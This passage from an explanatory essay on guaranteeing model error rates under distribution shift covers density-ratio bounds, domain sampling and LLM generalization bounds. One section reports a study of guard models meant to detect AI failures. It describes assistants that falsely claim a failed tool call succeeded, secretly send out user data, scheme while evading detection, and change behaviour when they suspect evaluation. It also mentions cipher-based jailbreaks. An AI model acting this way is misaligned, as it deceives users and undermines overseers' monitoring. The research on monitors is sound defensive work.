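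To separate the two, researchers could have people label the same inputs under the old rule and again under the new one, then compare models pretrained on collections of different sizes, with and without the new rule in the input. Without the rule, every model's error rates on the two sets of labels should add up to at least q, by the inequality. How much pretraining helps when the rule is included is still an open question.

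### Failures unlike the ones collected

Many chatbot developers run a second model, called a guard model, which reads each conversation and flags the unsafe ones. A guard model learns from labelled examples of misbehaviour, and a new kind of misbehaviour may look nothing like them. More varied examples could help by teaching the guard what unsafe conversations have in common. But the guard could also learn each kind separately, in which case it would still miss the next new kind.

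Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether guards can detect kinds of failure that were missing from their training data. They trained the guards themselves because commercial guards have already trained on large collections of known failures. They fine-tuned existing language models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and held out seven kinds of failure for testing. One is deception about tools. Every call to an outside function succeeded in the training conversations. In one test conversation, a function that should create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. Other test sets contain jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), assistants that secretly send out user data, and assistants that plan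 harm in their visible reasoning while trying to avoid detection.

Each guard gives a conversation a score, and Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that a guard flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind. They then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations the guard caught. A guard built on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of the unsafe conversations that resembled its training set, but its recall averaged only 31.3% over the seven unfamiliar kinds. The paper gives the average as 38.8% because it includes the familiar set.

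They then added variety to the training data. For each kind of failure, they trained six guards, each on the original data plus one of the other six test sets, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it, which they call the union. They also trained a single guard on the original data plus all six other sets. Both methods benefit from similarities among the seven kinds, so if the single guard does better than the union, it must have learned something from the mixture that the six guards did not learn from the separate sets.

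| Failure type (Gemma 2 9B) | Original training data | Any of six separate guards | One guard trained on all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

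The mixture made a large difference for scheming and hidden tool use. Elsewhere the single guard did about as well as the union or worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with some types of failure and that developers should not rely on it alone. The comparison slightly favors the union, because its six guards may each flag a different 1% of safe conversations, giving it a false alarm rate of up to 6%, compared with 1% for the single guard.

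Feng's team ran the same comparison on six models from two families, and the result depended more on the kind of failure than on the model. For all six, the single guard did better than the union on scheming and worse on controlling behaviour. For the smallest Gemma model, adding the six extra sets lowered recall on controlling behaviour from 72.0% to 68.6%. No guard caught more than about a tenth of the insecure code. The wording of a conversation containing such code is harmless and the danger is a flaw in the code, such as a database query that lets a stranger insert commands, so examples of flattery and threats probably don't help a guard detect it.

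Web-scale pretraining had not prevented any of this. Feng and colleagues accept that the test conversations are not out-of-distribution relative to Gemma's pretraining text. They argue that a model learns which behaviour counts as unsafe from its later training, so pretraining on web text about deception may not affect its verdicts. The experiment is consistent with that argument, but it is a limited test of variety because it added only six kinds of failure, and a developer's own guard will have trained on many more.

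A different approach is to check whether a conversation resembles the training data at all. One detector fits a normal distribution to the model's internal activations on safe training conversations and measures how far a new conversation lies from the mean, relative to the distribution's spread in that direction. Another measures how unlikely the text is under a model trained on safe conversations. Adding both to the Gemma 2 9B guard raised average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%, but recall on the two kinds of tool deception and on insecure code stayed below 3%.

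Such detectors also flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. With both detectors, the monitor flagged 97.8% of a set of safe conversations that the team had translated into Swahili. When the team added 20 Swahili conversations to the activation detector's data, its false alarm rate in Swahili dropped from 98.4% to 7.6%, and it caught about as many failures as before. So once a developer knows that a kind of input is missing, a very small sample of it can be enough, as it was for the sketches in Mayilvahanan et al.'s experiments.

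### Inputs that depend on the model

A certificate assumes that the deployment distribution exists independently of the model. This is nearly true for photographs of parcels. But when an agent works through a task step by step, its inputs depend partly on its earlier actions, so each version of the model has its own deployment distribution.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of the steps it takes from familiar situations, and that a mistake leaves it in a situation it cannot handle, so every later step goes wrong too. In a session of 100 steps, about 37 will go wrong on average. A certificate computed on records of people doing the same work could put the error rate near 1% and be correct about those records, because people rarely get into the situations that the agent's mistakes create. Steps within a session are also not independent, so 10,000 steps from 100 sessions are closer to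 100 independent examples. Hoeffding's margin is 12.2 percentage points for 100 examples, compared with 1.22 for 10,000.

Variety can help here if the training data show how to recover. If the agent gets back on track half the time at each step after a mistake, the share of wrong steps settles at about 2%. Web text and pictures mostly show finished work, and less often the mistakes and corrections that led to it. Developers can collect such examples by running the agent and then train on them, but training changes the model that produced them.

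Users also adapt to the model. If couriers notice that the firm's model overlooks damage on the underside, some will photograph parcels from above, and the error rate will rise although neither the parcels nor the model has changed. Adversaries look for such errors deliberately, and Miller and colleagues' linear trend need not hold for inputs chosen because the model gets them wrong. High average accuracy also gives little protection against repeated attempts. If a harmful request succeeds with one phrasing in a thousand, a person who tries a thousand phrasings at random has a 63% chance of at least one success.

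More varied safety training closes the gaps that attackers have already found. For example, one jailbreak in Feng and colleagues' test set hides a dangerous question in a cipher, and a developer can train against ciphers. But they note that defences against one attack often fail against new ones, and that after years of jailbreak research the most promising methods monitor the model instead of trying to fix it. In their scheming conversations, the assistant also mentions in its reasoning that it may be under evaluation, and changes its behaviour as a result. If a deployed model did this, the certification sample would differ from deployment simply because it was a test.

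### ARC-AGI-3, a test built to be new

Researchers can test whether models handle inputs that neither the web nor the models' own past contains by inventing such inputs. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and what it sees at each point depends on what it has done so far. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people solve all the environments. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on environments that the Foundation does not publish.

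Scores then rose quickly, to 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to the Foundation's reports. The March and September scores both come from models with web-scale pretraining. The September score also depends on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Foundation's standard harness, which the Foundation treats as the fair basis for comparison. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The training data cannot explain the 37-point difference, because the model was the same.

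The simple coverage view does not explain the rise. The web in March already contained countless games and descriptions of games, yet a model trained on it scored almost nothing, and the web did not change enough in six months to account for 62 points. A version of the coverage view in which developers add the missing data could explain it, since anyone who knows the format can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. Keeping the test environments private prevents copying but not this kind of domain contamination.

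Transfer could also explain the gains, since training on other long tasks such as programming may have made models better at exploring, keeping track of what they have tried and revising a guess. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, because developers do not publish what they trained on between March and September. Testing the same models on interactive tasks in a format that no developer had seen before training ended would help. A gain there similar to the gain on ARC-AGI-3 would favor transfer, while a much smaller one would suggest that developers had covered the ARC-AGI-3 format in training.

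Such a comparison assumes that a model that does well on one unfamiliar test tends to do well on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked this assumption for language models. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on up to 128 examples from one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly measured accuracy on that dataset and on seven others built in different ways.

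A model that gets better at a task usually improves on all the datasets, so its scores would rise together even without a general ability to handle new data. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect the way effective robustness does, by keeping only the difference between each score on unfamiliar data and its predicted value. Suppose that at some point in training the predicted scores on two unfamiliar datasets are 60% and 55%, and the model gets 64% and 52%. The differences are +4 and −3 percentage points. If there is a general ability to handle new data beyond ordinary accuracy, the differences should tend to have the same sign.

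The team found no such tendency. Two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models or depend on which dataset the team had used for fine-tuning. Raw scores also varied between datasets. OPT with 30 billion parameters scored 96.1% on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and 86.0% on a similar one, but 49.7% on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs where guessing gives 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored higher than OPT on PAWS (69.6%) but lower on a set of science questions (60.7% against 76.8%).

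This is a problem for the transfer view if that view means that varied pretraining gives a model one general ability to cope with unfamiliar inputs. It fits better with Shi and colleagues' finding that CLIP's advantage mostly disappears after accounting for accuracy on both kinds of data. The experiment is small, though, covering one task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the team could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. Many of the scores also stayed close to chance throughout, and differences between scores that barely change are mostly noise, which would hide any common pattern.

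## What a guarantee can claim on this evidence

Good results on one unfamiliar dataset may not carry over to the next, so they do not show that a certificate holds under new shifts. A certificate can still be useful when deployment inputs differ slightly from the certification sample, provided someone can say how much they differ. A claim that deployment inputs are "effectively" in-distribution therefore needs to include a numerical measure of that difference.

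### Total variation and the density ratio

Write P for the distribution behind the certification sample and Q for the deployment distribution. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Now take as the event E that the model gets a case wrong, where a case is an input together with its correct answer. The error rate is P(E) on the certification source and Q(E) in use. These two probabilities cannot differ by more than the largest gap, so

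Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.1, the parcel firm's ceiling rises from 3.2% to about 13%.

The density ratio works by multiplication. Suppose no case is more than w times as common in use as in the certification source, so that q(x, y) ≤ w × p(x, y) for every input x and answer y. Adding up both sides over the cases that the model gets wrong gives

Q(E) ≤ w × P(E)

With w = 5, the firm's ceiling becomes 16%.

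Without more information nobody can improve on these formulas, because the inputs that become more common may all be ones the model gets wrong. To keep the winter error rate below 5%, the firm would need a total variation distance of at most 0.018 or a density ratio of at most 1.56. In the earlier example, where lamplit photographs go from 5% of the sample to 30% of winter inputs, the distance is 0.25 and the ratio is 6, which give ceilings of 28% and 19%. These ceilings are the same for both of the firm's models, although one has a winter error rate of 7.0% and the other 2.5%.

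The density ratio gives a tighter bound for very accurate models, since a ceiling of 0.1% becomes 0.5% with w = 5 but 10.1% with a distance of 0.1. However, the ratio is infinite if any input in use is one that the certification source never produces, such as a parcel covered in snow. Combining the two ideas avoids this. If a share ε of the inputs in use may be anything, and the rest are at most w times as common as before, the error rate in use is at most w × P(E) + ε. With w = 2 and ε = 1%, the firm's ceiling is 7.4%. This is probably the fairest way to quantify the coverage view, but someone still has to justify these values of w and ε.

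### What web-scale data contributes to these numbers

Both measures compare the certification source with deployment, so the pretraining data affect them only if the firm certifies its model on a random sample of those data. Zhao represents broad pretraining data as a mixture of many sources. If the firm's photographs match one source that makes up a share α of the mixture, then no case is more than 1/α times as common in use as in the mixture, so the error rate in use is at most the error rate on the mixture divided by α. This guarantee is valid, and it is the best case for the coverage view.

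Suppose that one web image in 10,000 is like the firm's photographs. To guarantee an error rate below 5% in use by testing on web images, the firm must show that the error rate on web images overall is below 0.0005%. Even if the model makes no mistakes, that takes about 600,000 labelled web images at 95% confidence, and only about 60 of them would resemble the firm's photographs. The firm could get the same 5% ceiling by labelling 59 of its own photographs and finding no mistakes, so the other web images add nothing to the guarantee. A more varied mixture of web images would require even more labels, because each source would have a smaller share.

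In practice the firm would not know the share either, because, as Zhao points out, the training mixture is usually opaque and uncontrolled.

### Overlap between distributions of photographs

Keeping a density ratio at or below 5 is a demanding requirement when each case has many measurements, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They study how researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, adjusting for characteristics such as age and medical history. Many of the methods need strict overlap, meaning that a person's chance of having received the treatment, given those characteristics, always lies between some η and 1 − η. By Bayes' theorem, this is the same as capping the density ratio between the two groups in both directions. For groups of equal size, a cap of 5 corresponds to an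 η of 1/6.

The same mathematics applies to summer and winter photographs. Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell them apart with accuracy above 1 − η, or 83%. The firm's certificate requires the cap in only one direction, which raises the limit to 90%. A total variation distance of 0.1 is far stricter, because no classifier could then identify the season with more than 55% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

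Small differences add up across features. Suppose a photograph has many independent features, each present in 50% of summer photographs and 55% of winter ones. The density ratio is at most 1.1 for one feature, but it can reach 1.1¹⁷, or just over 5, for 17 features and nearly 14,000 for 100. A classifier that counts the features present would guess the season correctly about 69% of the time with 100 features and 94% of the time with 1,000. D'Amour and colleagues prove a general version. If the density ratio is capped at 5 and there are 10,000 unrelated features, the averages of the two groups can differ by only about 0.018 standard deviations per feature. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise treats strict overlap as a strong requirement in studies with many characteristics.

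The features of a photograph are closely related, though, which can make the requirement much easier to meet. If summer and winter photographs differ only in how often people took them under lamps, the density ratio is 6 however many pixels there are. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which a stronger assumption about how the groups differ reduces the overlap a researcher needs. The firm would have to know that nothing else changed, including the cameras, couriers and packaging.

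The firm could test part of this by training a classifier to guess the season. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the cap of 5 is wrong, but a poor result wouldn't confirm the cap, because a better classifier might still succeed. The firm could also limit its certificate to photographs that might have come from either season and pass the others to staff. But with a classifier that is right 95% of the time, at most 30% of the pooled photographs would meet the cap of 5, by a result D'Amour and colleagues derive for dropping cases without overlap.

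Two other methods use more information about the shift. The first estimates the density ratio for each input and weights the certification examples by it. Zhao notes that estimating this ratio in high dimensions is itself an out-of-distribution problem. The second, a bound by Ben-David and collaborators that Zhao sets out, replaces total variation with a smaller distance, which counts only the differences that show up when two models from a chosen class disagree. The firm could estimate this distance from unlabelled winter photographs. But the bound also includes the lowest combined error that any one model in the class can achieve on both seasons, which depends on the correct answers for winter.

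### The linear trend as evidence about the next shift

The lines that Miller and colleagues fitted are much tighter than any of these bounds, but each line is a regression in which the data points are models. An R² of 0.99 over 949 models means that the line would probably fit another similar model well on the same two test sets. It doesn't measure how well the line would fit on a third test set, because the regression contains only one shift, however many models it includes. The 95% confidence intervals that Miller and colleagues plot for each model's accuracy account only for chance in which test examples the researchers drew.

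The firm needs labelled winter photographs to fit the line anyway, and with 1,000 of them it can directly certify a fixed model for that winter, with a margin of 3.9 percentage points. The guarantee comes from these photographs, but the line is still useful for predicting how models the firm has not yet tested in winter would do.

Results on many past shifts could support a claim about the next one if the past shifts were a random sample of the shifts that can occur. But the dataset pairs that Miller and colleagues tested were not a random sample, so their results do not show how often a linear trend will hold.

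### The number of domains as the sample size

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, analyse the case where the shifts are a random sample. They assume that the observed and new domains, such as hospitals or parcel depots, are drawn from the same distribution over a family of domains. They then study the share of the family on which a model's error rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

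Suppose the firm keeps its model unchanged, picks 20 depots at random from a large network, and finds that the error rate is below 5% at every one. If a share p of all depots would fail this test, the chance that 20 random depots all pass is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is 13.9%, so at 95% confidence up to 13.9% of the depots may still fail. If one of the 20 had failed, this upper limit would be 21.6%.

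| Randomly chosen domains, all of which pass | Share of all domains that may still fail, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

More photographs from the same depots would not lower these figures. A million from each of the 20 would establish each depot's error rate almost exactly, but up to 14% of all depots might still fail. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) prove a bound on the average error over new domains, with one term that shrinks with the total number of examples and another that shrinks only with the number of domains. With 20 domains of 10,000 examples each, at 95% confidence, the first term adds 1 percentage point and the second adds 99, which makes the bound useless. Getting the second term down to 5 points would take about 7,900 domains. The bound is looser than it would be for one model chosen in advance,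 because it has to hold for every model in a class at once. But even for one such model, Hoeffding's margin on the average error over 20 domains is 27 points. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) also concludes that an estimate of the error over unseen domains is uninformative for a practical number of training domains.

A model can also have a good average error across domains and still do badly on some of them. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a model with an average error of 25% that is perfect on three quarters of the domains and always wrong on the rest. But they also show that learning a model that works across a family of domains takes few domains if they are similar enough, as depots that use the same app and camera might be.

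The calculation in the table works only for domains that the developer kept out of training, and only if the next domain comes from the same family. A web collection therefore does not supply the 299 domains just by drawing on an enormous number of sites. *Rural Readiness* (2026), which proves a newer guarantee of this type, also assumes that the new domain comes from the same family. That assumption fails for a warehouse, which is not a random draw from the world's websites. Some families also produce new members very slowly. The firm gets one new winter a year, and 20 good winters in a row would still leave an upper bound of 14% on the share of bad ones, even if the climate, the couriers and the parcels stayed the same.

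### Bounds for language models

Researchers have also derived guarantees for language models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave the first ones for pretrained models that improve on what random guessing would achieve. Bounds of this type start from a model's error on the data and add a penalty for what it could have memorised. For an error rate, the penalty is roughly

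√( C × ln 2 / 2m )

where C is the size of the compressed model in bits and m is the number of training examples. A model that fits into few bits compared with the amount of data cannot have stored much of it. The 2023 bounds count each document as one example, so m is fairly small and the model has to be tiny once compressed. The compressed models with useful bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) instead count tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their dataset, Amber, contains 1.2 trillion tokens. Stored at 2 bits per parameter, Meta's LLaMA2-7B takes up about 14 billion bits, which gives a penalty of about 6 percentage points. The penalty for the 70-billion-parameter version is about 20 points. The resulting guarantee is that the smaller model's top choice for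 the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time and the larger model's at most 58.3%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The larger model gets the weaker guarantee, although it fits the text better.

Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, bound how well a transformer trained on documents from a simplified random process predicts the next token in a new document from the same process. All the documents share the same short-range language patterns, and each also has its own hidden context. They regard the process as a starting point for analysis and do not intend it to produce realistic text.

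| Source | One example is | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | a document | new documents from the same source as the training documents |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | a token | newly drawn next tokens after contexts that are already in the dataset |
| Kong and colleagues, 2026 | a document | new documents from the same simplified random process |

None of these is the distribution of requests that people send to a chatbot. Lotfi and colleagues state that their 2024 bounds do not apply to contexts that differ from those in the data, so the bounds do not cover even new text from the same websites. They argue that the bounds are still informative, because many different words can follow the same context and a model cannot predict them well by memorising the data.

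The bounds also apply to next-token prediction, while users care whether an answer is correct. The chat versions of LLaMA2, which Meta trained further for dialogue, have worse bounds than the original models. Lotfi and colleagues report a 97.9% correlation, across GPT-2 models of different sizes, between accuracy on other tasks and an estimate of the quantity they bound. But this is another regression over models on tasks researchers have already measured, so it has the same limitation as accuracy on the line.

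### Robustness as evidence beside a certificate

Supporters of broad pretraining can fairly reply that the bounds describe the worst case, and a change of season isn't chosen to expose a model's mistakes. The total variation bound would add 10 points to the error ceiling even for a model that never made an error. CLIP lost only about half as much accuracy on ImageNet-V2 as an ordinary model would have. Customers of a firm that uses the more robust model get fewer wrong decisions, whether or not the bounds reflect this.

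This is a strong argument for using such models, and it gives the firm a reason to prefer one of two models with the same certificate. The firm could also turn part of the advantage into a guarantee by dividing its 10,000 photographs by lighting and certifying the two groups separately, each at 97.5% confidence, so that both ceilings hold together with 95% confidence.

| | Ceiling in daylight | Ceiling under lamps | Ceiling with 30% under lamps |
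|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pretraining | 2.4% | 27.1% | 9.8% |
| Broad pretraining | 3.3% | 10.1% | 5.3% |

Unlike the single certificate, the grouped one shows the difference between the models, and it covers any mix of the two kinds of lighting. The broadly pretrained model's ceiling for winter is 5.3%, compared with 19% from the density ratio. The new ceilings assume that, within each kind of lighting, winter photographs come from the same distribution as summer ones, so they cover a change in the proportions of lighting but not the appearance of snow. They also depend on the firm having considered lighting in advance, as it would have if it had seen models fail on dark photographs.

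The firm can report robustness on past shifts separately from the guarantee, as evidence about what to expect from changes it cannot name. It might state that at 95% confidence the error rate is below 3.2% on photographs like last summer's, and that the error rate rose by less than one point in the two winters it has measured. Customers can then see that the first figure is based on 10,000 photographs and the second on two winters. The second figure also helps the firm decide how urgently it needs new labels. If past winters barely changed the error rate, a few hundred labelled photographs in December may be enough to check that this winter is similar. The firm would need a full certification sample before letting the model make decisions with a new camera or in a new country.
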